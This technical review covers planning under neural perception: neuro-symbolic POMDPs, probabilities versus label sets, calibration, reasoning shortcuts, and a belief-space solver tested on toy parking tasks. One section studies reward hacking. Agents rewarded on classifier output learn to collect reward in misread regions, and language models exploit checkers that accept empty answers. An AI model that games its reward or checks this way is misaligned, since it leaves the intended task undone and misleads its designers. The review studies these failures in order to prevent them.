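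Whether the car may park also depends on its percept, and the designer has little choice about this, because the definition of a POMDP that Yan and colleagues use requires states with the same observation to offer the same actions. If "park" were available only in the true parking cell, the agent could learn its position from the list of available actions. A designer who wants parking to depend on the true position can make "park" available everywhere and penalize parking in the wrong place.

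### Collecting the reward outside the zone

Suppose the designer of the toy classifier wants the agent to go to the zone below 2 and stay there. The classifier returns A for x up to 2.2. The agent can stay or move left by 0.5, and it earns 1 for every step at which it perceives A. From x = 2.6 it moves to 2.1, just outside the zone, where it receives A and earns the full reward for as long as it stays. It would earn no more by moving on to 1.6, inside the zone.

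If the agent is equally likely to start anywhere between 2.2 and 2.7, its first move takes it to somewhere between 1.7 and 2.2, with a 40% chance of landing in the misread strip. An agent coming from the right reaches the strip before the zone, and the reward gives it a reason to stop at the first A.

If the agent earns 1 for every step at which x is actually below 2, the optimal strategy changes. After the first move the agent receives A, and a planner that knows the classifier's border can calculate a 60% chance that the agent is in the zone. With β = 0.8, staying has value 0.6/(1 − 0.8) = 3. Moving left again takes the agent to between 1.2 and 1.7, which is certainly in the zone, so this move has value 0.6 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 and the agent makes it. The classifier, the percepts and the planner's knowledge are the same in both cases, but only the second reward gives the planner a reason to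 allow for the misread strip.

The same applies to the guarantees for the parking car. Its reward of 2048 counts the steps at which the label matches, so a car in any strip around its spot that the classifier mistakes for the spot would earn as much as a car in the spot itself.

When rewards are defined over true states, the designer can also control the agent's behavior by adjusting the penalty. With a penalty of 1000 for hitting the obstacle, the parking planner moved up from all three possible starting positions despite the risk of collision, because later rewards could make up for the penalty. With a penalty of 5000, it moved left first, and all three paths avoided the obstacle.

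### Learning to fool the classifier

To find places where the classifier is wrong, the toy agent needs a planner that contains the classifier's border, but a learning agent can find them by trial and error. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a robot rewarded by a classifier of successful outcomes may learn to reach states unlike any in the training data, which the classifier wrongly reports as successes. Fully preventing this would require failed examples that cover the whole state space, which is rarely practical, so the 2019 method asks a person to label a modest number of states during training. VICE, a method included in *SERL*, adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training data as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round.

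A classifier's false positives matter only if the agent can reach them. In the toy world, an agent that starts at 3.5 and moves in steps of 1 visits 2.5 and 1.5 but never enters the strip. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language models that learn from automatic answer checkers, draws the same conclusion about the checkers' false positives. In one study it covers, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty, which any language model can easily produce.

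False negatives usually do less damage than false positives. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents whose reward depends on a vision-language model's reading of the final screenshot. It argues that missed successes mainly slow learning, while false successes reinforce wrong behaviour. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) measured the effect of false successes in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An error-free extra reward model raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 100%. A simulated model that also gave some false rewards raised it to only 73.3%, even with an added bonus for exploration.

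The computer-use agents receive a reward corrected for the evaluator's average rate of each kind of error. This correction can help when errors occur at random, but it cannot move the toy agent out of the strip, because any reward computed from the label alone is the same at x = 2.1 as at x = 1.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

A middle course between percepts and true states is to track the stages of the task. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* with a reward machine, a small diagram of those stages. For an office robot, the stages might be "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "delivered". The robot moves from one stage to the next when its sensors report certain events. Because these reports may be wrong, the method keeps a belief over the stages and uses it to give the robot extra rewards that guide its learning.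 It also learns the diagram from the unreliable reports. The method performed about as well as methods given a handmade diagram, and better than a recurrent neural network without one.

Such a belief must allow for errors that repeat. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot trained to find gold and take it to a depot, though it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. One version of the robot treated every dig as independent evidence. At a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the probability it assigned to having found gold rose to 51% after two digs and would approach 100% with more, although the cell contains the same metal every time. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in one place. In another experiment, a driving agent with only a forward-facing camera learned to reverse through a red light, which it couldn't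 see from that direction.

Both agents received their training rewards for true events, not for percepts. The errors entered through each agent's record of its own progress, which it used to choose actions. Rewarding true events is therefore not enough if the agent acts on a faulty record. Li and colleagues corrected this with a model that estimates the current stage from the whole history instead of adding up separate reports. With this model, the mining robot dug in several different cells.

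## Should the network hand over one label, probabilities or a set of labels?

The parking network computes sixteen scores but passes only one label to the planner. The discarded scores can change which action is best, so a designer has to decide how much of the network's output the planner receives.

### A braking decision

Suppose a car's camera network has two classes, "clear" and "obstacle". Braking has a penalty of 1 and hitting an obstacle has a penalty of 100. If the probability of an obstacle is p, driving on has an expected penalty of 100p, so the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. But the top label is "clear" for any p below 50%. At p = 30%, a planner that treats the label as certain drives on, with an expected penalty of 30 instead of 1.

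A planner that receives only the label but allows for the classifier's mistakes does better, though it still brakes too often. Suppose that of 100 images labelled "clear", 95 have an obstacle probability of 0.1% and 5 have one of 30%. The average is about 1.6%, so the planner's best response to "clear" is to brake every time, at a total cost of 100, because driving on every time would have an expected cost of about 160. A planner that receives the probabilities brakes for the five doubtful images and drives on for the others, at a total expected cost of 14.5.

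Simeone (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that any agent that minimises expected cost needs only the probability of each state given its observation. A single label is enough if it changes exactly where the best action changes. The car's designer could arrange this by having the network report "obstacle" whenever p exceeds 1%. But on an icy road, where braking might cost 5, the right threshold is 5%, and the same label would make the car brake too readily. If the network reports probabilities, the planner can apply the current costs.

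Probabilities make planning harder, because Yan and colleagues define their POMDPs with a finite set of observations. In the toy classifier, softmax gives B the probability 1/(1 + e^(1.2 − h)), which is 47.5% at x = 2.1. To the right of x = 1, every position yields a different value. A planner that contains the network could therefore compute the agent's exact position there from one reading, but it would have infinitely many percepts and could not group those positions into regions that share a percept.

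A designer can limit the number of percepts by sorting the probabilities into bands, such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%", and treating each band as a percept. With two classes, the input regions that a ReLU network assigns to each band still have flat faces, because a fixed probability corresponds to a fixed difference between the two scores. With three or more classes, the faces are generally curved.

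### Calibration

The braking calculation assumed that an obstacle is present in 30% of the cases where the network outputs 30%. Under Simeone's definition, a network is calibrated if, among all observations that receive the same probabilities, each class occurs with those frequencies. The toy classifier is not calibrated, because it gives B a probability of 23% at every position from 0 to 1, and none of these positions belongs to B.

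A calibrated network may still be useless. If 2% of images contain an obstacle, a network that returns 2% for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the car brakes for every image. Calibration guarantees that an agent that receives nothing else does best by acting on the network's probabilities. It also makes the agent's estimate of its expected loss correct on average, though not for each image.

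The most common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, compares that probability with the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. Simeone points out that the result depends on the arbitrary choice of bins. A low average may also hide the errors that matter most when one mistake is much worse than the other. If the network returns 0.5% where the true frequency is 3%, it is off by only 2.5 percentage points, but the car drives on with an expected loss of 3 instead of braking with a loss of 1.

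Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides all scores by one constant before the softmax. The designer chooses the constant so that the probabilities fit the frequencies in held-out data. This often helps, but it can't change the order of the scores, so at x = 2.1 in the toy world, A keeps the higher probability at every temperature.

### From class probabilities to evidence

Even a calibrated network can mislead a planner that treats the network's output as an observation likelihood, which is an easy mistake to make. A classifier estimates the probability of each class given the image, under the mix of classes in its training data, but updating a belief in a POMDP requires the probability of the observation given each state.

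The conversion takes one division. Suppose half of the training images contained obstacles and the network returns 0.6 for "obstacle". Dividing each class probability by that class's share of the training data gives 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for "obstacle" and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for "clear". These numbers are proportional to the probabilities of the image in the two states, which is all that Bayes' rule needs. If obstacles occur in 2% of cases on the road, the updated probability is

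0.02 × 1.2 / (0.02 × 1.2 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 3%.

The car should still brake. If the network returns 0.3, the same calculation gives about 0.9%, and the car should drive on.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the training images show obstacles, the same share as on the road, and the network returns 0.2 for an obstacle. That figure already reflects how rare obstacles are. If the planner treats it as the probability of the image given an obstacle, multiplies it by the 2% again and normalizes, it gets 0.5%, and the car drives on despite a 20% risk.

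Davis (2020), in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors*, proves that a program can always recover these likelihoods, up to a common factor, from the class probabilities and the class proportions in the training data. In a simulation with 10,000 samples from two overlapping bell curves, the share of the first class rose from 50% to 80%. Classifying with the old probabilities then gave the wrong class for 15.9% of samples. Correcting the probabilities reduced this to 11.2%, matching the best possible decision boundary.

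However, errors on the rarer class rose from 319 to 756 out of 2,000. If that class were obstacles and the car braked only when "obstacle" was the top class, the total cost would rise from about 35,000 to about 77,000. Braking every time would cost 10,000. The corrected probabilities are right, but the planner has to weigh them by the costs instead of picking the more likely class.

Some systems skip the division by class frequency. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026) describes a sonar system that identifies underwater targets from several viewpoints and uses the network's class probabilities directly as likelihoods. The paper justifies this by assuming all classes are equally common, which is harmless if the training set was balanced.

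Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) make a similar assumption in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, which tests probabilities on simulated household tasks. Their program asks the vision-language model GPT-4.1 about each fact, such as whether a cabinet is open, and takes the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most likely answer, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the program rescales the probabilities of "true" and "false" so that they add up to one. It then collects the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, and searches for one plan that works in all of them. For example, if a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, the plan is to open the cabinet first.

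This probabilistic method solved 86.7% of the simple tasks, 57.1% of the medium ones and 66.7% of the hard ones. A version that turned the same model's answers into true-or-false facts solved 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. The test looks small, since all the percentages for the hard tasks are multiples of one ninth. The probabilistic method also accumulates evidence over successive images, so the gain may not come only from handing over probabilities.

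When it accumulates evidence, the program treats each answer as if it came from a balanced training set. Nobody knows what share of GPT-4.1's training images showed open cabinets, so Azran and colleagues could not have divided by that share to correct for this. A designer would instead have to measure how often each answer occurs in each state, using labelled images from similar homes. Scoring "null" as 0.5 leaves the belief unchanged, which is right only if "null" is equally likely whether the fact is true or false. A bowl that is out of view is more likely to be in the cabinet, so a "null" answer about the bowl is evidence that it is there.

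### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It doesn't require calibrated scores. The recipe in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), where the "labels" are a language model's candidate actions for a robot, carries over directly to the car:

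1. Collect 99 labelled images that the network has not been trained on.
2. For each image, compute one minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and, for 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

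The guarantee holds because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, provided the image comes from the same source as the other 99. Ninety of those places lie at or below the cut-off. A poor network therefore produces larger sets but has the same coverage.

With this cut-off, an image with a 30% obstacle probability gets the set {clear, obstacle}. The planner can then apply the max-min rule, which chooses the action with the best worst case over the set. The worst-case loss is 100 for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car brakes.

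*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that sets with this rule are the best interface for an agent that wants a result guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. An agent that minimises expected cost needs more than a set, because a set doesn't quantify risk, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. For example, the agent can receive the same set {clear, obstacle} whether the probability of an obstacle is 20% or 80%.

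The 95% guarantee ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. At an obstacle probability of 3%, driving on causes no loss in 97% of cases, so an agent that only needs a good result in 95% of cases drives on. Simeone's remedy is to average the loss over the worst 5% of cases. Three fifths of these are collisions, so driving on has an average loss of 60 there, and the agent brakes.

Coverage is also an average over all images. If only 2% of images contain an obstacle, a network that always returns {clear} has 98% coverage and misses every obstacle. A designer can avoid this by computing a separate cut-off from obstacle images. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires a guarantee for each action the agent chooses. Without a guarantee for each action, a car that brakes 96% of the time could hit something every time it drives on and still have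 a good result in 96% of cases. The stricter guarantee may lead to larger sets and make the agent take the safe default action more often.

The counting argument fails when an agent acts repeatedly, because each action affects the next image, so the images are no longer independent samples from one source. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes work that builds sets for several steps at once. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) applies the method to a robot's whole map of labelled objects. Its planner reaches a user-set mission completion rate without a model of the sensor.

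*Proof-of-Perception* (2026) computes a set at each perception step of a system that answers questions about images, and spends more computing time where the set is large. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, combine sets with logical background knowledge. For example, a program can use the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once to remove that combination from the set. This does not reduce coverage as long as the rule is true.

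### An "unknown" label

A network can also return "unknown" instead of a label. Suppose the toy classifier does this whenever its top probability is below 60%. It then returns A up to x = 1.8, "unknown" from there to about 2.6, and B beyond. The misread strip from 2 to 2.2 now falls within "unknown", so an agent that receives A is certain to be in the zone and can no longer collect the reward for A from outside it. But the agent gets no useful label on a fifth of the line.

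This works because the toy network makes its mistakes where its two scores are close. In the braking decision, the car should brake at an obstacle probability of 3%, but "clear" then has 97%, so the network doesn't return "unknown". The table gives the expected cost of each interface for three images. The set uses the 15% cut-off from above, and the network returns "unknown" when its top probability is below 80%. The car brakes if the set contains "obstacle" or the label is "unknown".

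| Interface | 0.1% obstacle | 3% obstacle | 30% obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| Set of labels | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Label or "unknown" | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The set and the "unknown" label fail at 3% because their thresholds don't depend on the costs. A designer could lower the set's threshold to 1%, but would have to change it again if the costs changed.

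Simeone therefore treats abstention as an action with its own loss. Suppose the car can ask a remote operator, who is always right, at a loss of 0.2. The expected loss of asking is then 0.2 plus p, because the car still has to brake if there is an obstacle. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.2% and 80%. The planner needs p to tell whether it falls in this range, so the planner should decide when to abstain. Run-time guards and the threshold checks in computer-use agents apply a simpler version, with a fixed rule for when to stop.

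### Letting the plan correct the network

The choice of interface affects whether the network can learn from the planner's errors. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces an error. If the network passes on only its top label, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes that label, so the planner's error doesn't show which way to adjust them. Probabilities and graded truth values change smoothly with the weights, so the planner's error can be used to train the network.

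DeepProbLog (2018), an early system of this kind, is a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When "stop" is the correct action in the training data, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Logic Tensor Networks did something similar with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

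Probabilistic logic shields followed in 2023. They multiply the probability an agent gives each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If driving on carries a 30% risk and stopping carries none, an agent that would drive on with probability 0.8 does so with probability 0.74. The shield reduces the risk but ignores how severe a collision would be.

*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) extends the idea to plans of several steps. Its main test is Blocksworld, where a planner has to restack blocks one at a time. A network takes an image and outputs its confidence, between 0 and 1, that each block rests on each other block or on the table.

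Only a block with nothing on top may move. The program represents this rule with a "clear" value for each block, which is the product of (1 − v) over all other blocks, where v is the value for that other block resting on it. If only b rests on c, with value 0.9, then c's clear value is 0.1, and moving c has little effect until the plan has moved b away. The program simulates three steps, compares the result with the goal, and uses the gradient to adjust the plan and, if the designer wishes, the network. It then executes the high-confidence moves and plans again.

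These values aren't proper probabilities. Suppose exactly one of a and b rests on c, with equal chances. Then c is never clear, yet the product gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 as the chance that it is. A belief over whole states would avoid this error but would need a much longer list of numbers.

The method solved 596 of 600 Blocksworld tasks from the PlanBench benchmark, while o1-preview, a language model from 2024, solved 587. It also solved 196 of 200 tasks in a transport domain and 33 of 55 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where o1-preview solved 188 and 7. Newer language models plan far better than o1-preview, and ordinary search solves all Blocksworld tasks of three to five blocks once it has the correct facts. The method scored 596 whether the program received the true facts, a fixed network's values or the values of a network that it adjusted during planning, so adjusting the network did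 not improve the score on clear images.

The evidence for joint adjustment comes from 100 tasks with blurred images. The program solved 59 with the network fixed and 83 with joint adjustment. This is a substantial gain, since Wei and AbdAlmageed did not retrain the network on blurred images. However, they did not compare their method with a planner that tracks several possible states, like the household program of Azran and colleagues.

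The program can also reduce its error without finding a better plan. It computes both the starting state and the goal from images, so it can adjust those values until start and goal look more alike. A penalty limits this by keeping the adjusted values close to the original ones. Wei and AbdAlmageed checked whether the plans worked in the true state, but not whether the adjusted values were closer to the truth.

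### Symbols that work but mean something else

Joint training can teach a network the wrong concepts even when every action is correct. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns "red light" and "pedestrian" from dashcam images labelled only with the correct action. A network that swaps the two concepts still predicts "stop" whenever it should. More images don't help, even if they cover every combination of the concepts, because the correct and swapped networks lead to the same action on all of them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut and defines it as a set of concept predictions that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

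If the car only needs this one rule, the shortcut does no harm. It can do harm when someone changes the rules, and being able to change them is supposed to be the advantage of a separate symbolic model. Suppose the same network goes into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The network labels pedestrians as a red light, so in an emergency the ambulance doesn't stop for them.

The simplest way to avoid shortcuts is to train the network on labelled concepts and keep it fixed while the planner runs. Its mistakes are then ordinary misclassifications, which a test set can reveal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) calls supervision of the concepts the only general and certain remedy, but notes that concept labels are seldom available. Marconato and colleagues write that ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every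 combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

Better rules or data can sometimes replace the labels. A network that learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leave only the correct reading. For the car, a rule that red and green lights never occur together helps, because the network can then no longer read a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and gives algorithms that search for shortcuts and add constraints to remove them. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that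 how the rules enter the training also matters a great deal.

Another approach leaves the shortcuts in place and looks for signs of them. A method called bears trains five to ten networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different concepts. All of them have to recognise green lights in the same way, but they may differ on red lights and pedestrians. Their averaged prediction is therefore uncertain about the concepts whose meaning the training data do not settle, and a person can label those first.

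So far, these remedies work better on small problems than on real images. Marconato and colleagues list four strategies tried on BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real driving scenes, and none of them prevented all shortcuts. One of the four, labelling the concepts, had been enough on three simpler benchmarks. Large pretrained models may start with better concepts because they have learned from many tasks at once, but they still misread some basic visual features. A designer who lets the planner adjust the network therefore has to measure the accuracy of each percept on a test set with labelled concepts, before and after the adjustment, as well as the success of the plans.

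## How can an agent plan when its percepts do not settle where it is?

An agent is still unsure of its position even when its network has learned every concept correctly, because one label covers a whole region of the state space. The agent can narrow down its possible positions by combining successive labels with knowledge of its own moves, and then choose the action with the highest expected reward over the positions that remain.

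### The neuro-symbolic POMDP

Yan and colleagues developed the model behind the parking car for this kind of planning and published it, together with a solver, in 2023 and 2024. They call the model a neuro-symbolic POMDP. Besides a finite set of actions and a reward, it has these parts:

- The agent state is a pair (loc, per). The local state loc is the agent's memory, such as the preferred parking spot, and has finitely many possible values. The percept per is the latest label from the network.
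- The environment state s is a point in a continuous space, such as the car's two coordinates.
- The perception function obs(loc, s) gives the percept for each local state and environment state.
- The agent's transition function gives the probability of each new local state, given the agent state and the action.
- The environment's transition function gives the probability of each new environment state, given the old one and the action. Only finitely many new states may follow from any one state.

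At each step, the agent first chooses an action that its current agent state allows. Its local state then changes to loc′, while the environment moves from s to s′. Finally, the network reads s′, and the agent stores the new percept per′ = obs(loc′, s′). The agent has no other access to the environment's state.

Some combinations of agent state and environment state can never occur. The toy classifier returns A up to x = 2.2 and B beyond, so an agent at position 2.1 can perceive A but never B, although the designer wanted B there. Yan and colleagues call the possible combinations percept compatible and leave all others out of the model.

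A neuro-symbolic POMDP has infinitely many hidden states, and each one always produces the same percept for a given local state. In the version of the textbook POMDP that *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) uses, the world has finitely many hidden states. Each state produces observations with given probabilities, so the same state may look different on two visits.

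Other continuous POMDPs may also use a neural network as their observation function. Yan and colleagues say their model differs mainly in that the agent stores the percept in its own state and updates its memory based on it. The parking car, for example, reconsiders its preferred spot only when the stored label is closer to the other spot, so a network error can change the car's destination as well as its next move.

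### Updating the belief

For discounted rewards, an agent can plan optimally from its agent state and its belief about the environment, without keeping the full history. Suppose the belief is a density b(s), the agent takes action a, and it then receives the percept per′. The update first predicts where the action leads:

p(s′) = ∫ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) ds.

Bayes' rule multiplies p(s′) by the probability of the new percept in s′ and divides by the overall probability of that percept. Since perception is deterministic, the probability of the percept in s′ is 1 if s′ lies in its preimage and 0 if it does not. Hence

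b′(s′) = p(s′) / (total of p over the preimage of per′) inside the preimage, and 0 outside.

The agent also learns its new local state, but this adds no information. The probability of loc′ depends only on the old agent state and the action, both of which the agent knows, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator.

Suppose the agent in the toy world starts with a uniform belief over the positions from 1 to 3. It receives A, which leaves a uniform belief over the positions from 1 to 2.2. It then steps right by 1, so the predicted positions run from 2 to 3.2. With probability 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, it receives A again, and only the positions from 2 to 2.2 remain. The second A is a wrong label, because the designer wanted B everywhere above 2, but the agent can use it to locate itself to within 0.2. A step of 0.5 to the left will then certainly take it into the zone.

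An agent that trusts its labels takes A to mean that x is below 2. After the first A it believes that x is between 1 and 2, and after the step it believes that x is between 2 and 3. The second A then has probability zero, so the update divides zero by zero. If a programmer repaired this by restarting the agent's belief from the latest label, the agent would conclude that it is in the zone and stay where it is, although every position that could have produced these two labels is outside the zone.

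### The value of a belief

Planning requires knowing how much reward the agent can earn from each belief. There are infinitely many beliefs, each a function on a continuous space, so a table cannot list the reward for every one. Yan and colleagues adapt a representation developed for finite POMDPs that uses a set of functions, each of which stands for a plan.

The toy agent still gets a reward of 1 for every step at which x is truly below 2, with a discount factor of 0.8, but it now also gets a penalty of 0.5 for each move to the left. The plan "stay for ever" has a total discounted reward of 5 from any position below 2 and 0 from any other. The plan "move left by 0.5, then stay" yields −0.5 + 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5 from below 2 (unless the edge of the world is in the way), −0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 3.5 from between 2 and 2.5, and −0.5 from further right. Each plan's value from position x is therefore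 a function α(x) that is constant on a few intervals, and its value for a belief is the average of α(x) over that belief.

Let q be the probability that the agent is in the misread strip from 2 to 2.2, and suppose it is otherwise in the zone. Staying is worth 5(1 − q), and moving is worth 4.5 − q. These values are equal at q = 1/8, so the agent should stay when q is smaller and move when it is larger. After the first A in the example above, q is 1/6, so moving is better, at 4.33 compared with 4.17 for staying.

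The best value for each q is the higher of the two lines, so its graph bends upward at the crossing. The best value is convex for any number of plans, because the maximum of linear functions is always convex. Convexity means that information never lowers a planner's expected value. If a reliable sensor showed whether the agent was in the strip, the agent would choose the better plan in each case and earn 5 × 5/6 + 3.5 × 1/6 = 4.75 on average.

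The functions may need more pieces than the perception partition has. Positions 1.9 and 2.1 both produce the percept A, but moving left is worth 4.5 from one and 3.5 from the other. Yan and colleagues point out that even the best achievable value may not be constant on each of finitely many regions, but a finite set of piecewise-constant functions can approximate it.

### Working backward one step

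The solver builds new functions from old ones by adding one action to the front of a plan. Suppose the toy agent has received B, so x lies between 2.2 and 4. It will move left by 0.5 and look again. If it then receives A, it will stay forever, and if it receives B, it will move left once more and then stay.

Yan and colleagues' procedure for this has four stages. It moves the whole region, here to the interval from 1.7 to 3.5. It splits the result wherever the percept or the value of the follow-up plan changes, which is at 2, 2.2 and 2.5. It then traces each piece back to where it came from and, when an action has several possible outcomes or the reward changes within a region, intersects the pieces that these produce. In this example the region breaks into four pieces:

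| Position before the move | After the move | New percept | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.7 to 2.0 | A | 3.5 |
| 2.5 to 2.7 | 2.0 to 2.2 | A | −0.5 |
| 2.7 to 3.0 | 2.2 to 2.5 | B | 2.3 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | B | −0.9 |

An agent that starts at 2.6 does worse than one that starts at 2.8, although it is closer to the zone. Its first move takes it into the misread strip, where it receives A and stops. The planner calculates this from the classifier's border at 2.2 and the zone's border at 2. It can then replace the plan with one that takes another step left after the first A.

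A single backward step turned one region into four pieces. All positions in a piece have the same value, so the solver needs to evaluate only one point per piece.

### Why the exact method fails

In principle, a program could apply this step to every combination of plans until the values settle. Yan and colleagues prove that the values converge and that each stage needs only finitely many functions. But the number of functions explodes. A new plan consists of an action followed by a choice of one old function for every agent state that may come next. With n old functions, the number of new ones is

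(number of actions) × n^(number of agent states).

If the toy agent can only stay or move left by 0.5, it has two actions and two agent states, one for each of the percepts A and B. Starting from one function, the method produces 2 functions in the first step, then 8, 128, 32,768 and more than two billion in the next four. The parking car with two spots has five actions and 2 × 16 = 32 agent states. For the car, the method produces 5 functions in the first step and could produce 5 × 5³², or about 10²³, in the second.

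Solvers for finite POMDPs face the same growth. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, point-based value iteration, which improves the values only at a limited set of beliefs and keeps one good plan for each. The agent may later hold a belief outside this set, so the program can look one step ahead before it chooses an action.

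### Closing in from both sides

NS-HSVI, Yan and colleagues' solver, is a point-based method that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best value. It adapts heuristic search value iteration, a 2004 algorithm for finite POMDPs.

The lower bound is the maximum over a set of piecewise constant functions. The set starts with a single function, the reward the agent can guarantee by repeating one action forever. Each update at a belief adds a function. The solver computes its values as in the table above for regions to which the belief gives some probability, and assigns the worst possible value to all other regions. The bound is therefore accurate near the beliefs the search has visited but may be very pessimistic elsewhere.

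The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each with a number that the belief's true value cannot exceed. For the parking car without obstacles, these numbers start at 1000/(1 − 0.8) = 5000. Because the value function is convex, the value of a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of their values, so the list also bounds the values of mixtures of its beliefs. In a finite POMDP this covers every belief, because each is a mixture of beliefs that are certain of one state. A finite list cannot cover every belief when there are infinitely many states.

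Yan and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the difference between the new belief and the closest available mixture. Two beliefs that agree on all but 1% of their probability can differ in value by at most 1% of the range between the worst and best possible totals. For the parking car, that range is 5000, so the values can differ by at most 50. But this measure ignores how far apart the points are. If one belief is certain of the point (1.00, 1.00) and the other of (1.01, 1.00), they share no probability, and the bound allows their values to differ by the full 5000. The upper bound is therefore useful mainly for the beliefs on the list and mixtures of them.

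The search starts from the initial belief and repeats these steps:

1. It computes what each action would be worth according to the upper bound and picks the best. If the action is worse than it looked, its upper bound falls, and the search later tries another.
2. It updates both bounds at the current belief.
3. For each percept that may follow, it compares the gap between the bounds with the gap it can tolerate at that depth, and weights the excess by the percept's probability. It goes on to the belief with the largest result.
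4. Once the gap is small enough, it returns along the same path and updates both bounds again at every belief.

The tolerated gap grows with depth because discounting reduces the effect of later errors. With a final accuracy of 0.001 and a discount factor β of 0.8, a gap of about 0.009 is acceptable ten steps ahead. Yan and colleagues prove that the search ends and that the resulting strategy's total reward is within the chosen accuracy of the best possible from the initial belief.

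### Points or regions

To run this search, a program has to store beliefs in a form it can update exactly. Yan and colleagues tried two such forms.

A particle belief is a list of weighted points that is easy to update. The program moves each point, drops those whose percept does not match, and rescales the weights of the rest. But the list may not include the true position. Suppose that after the first A the toy agent holds the points 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, and its true position is 1.1. It steps right by 1 and receives A at 2.1. Its three points have moved to 2.3, 2.7 and 3.1, where the network returns B, so the program drops all three and the agent has no belief left, even though it knows its classifier perfectly. Programs usually guard against this by drawing many more points, which slows planning.

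A region belief spreads probability evenly over one or more polygons, or their equivalents in other dimensions. In the same example, it covers the whole interval from 1 to 2.2 and gives the correct answer. When a move has several possible outcomes, as when the car slips upward, the belief becomes a set of regions, which may overlap.

Beliefs made of regions place stricter conditions on the dynamics. A move must turn a uniform distribution into one that is uniform on each of finitely many regions. The car's moves meet this condition because they only shift regions. The calculations take longer because they involve intersections and volumes of polytopes. When the belief contains more than one region, the solver uses an approximate upper bound instead of the exact one.

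Yan and colleagues tested how a wrong starting position affects region-based and particle-based beliefs. They computed values in advance, then shifted the starting points by various distances and compared the lower bounds for the shifted beliefs. The region-based bounds were at least as high as the particle-based ones in every case.

### Parking with obstacles

The experiments used both parking squares, each with one parking spot, and included runs of the smaller square without its obstacle. Yan and colleagues aimed for a gap of 0.001 between the bounds for the initial belief. They report gaps from 0.0004 to about 0.013, with the widest in a run on the smaller square with the obstacle.

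The strategies show that a planner that uses a belief can choose one action that suits every possible starting point, without first learning which is the true one. Under the penalty of 5000, for example, the planner's first move was to the left. At two of the three possible starting points the edge of the square blocks the car, so it stays where it is, and at the third it moves.

The table gives the solver's run times and the number of regions in all the functions it stored. It includes the aircraft example below.

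| Task | Initial belief | Regions stored | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 by 4, one obstacle | 5 points | 47,719 | 42 |
| | 1 region | 35,751 | 80 |
| Parking, 8 by 8, four obstacles | 3 points | 1,410,799 | 1,820 |
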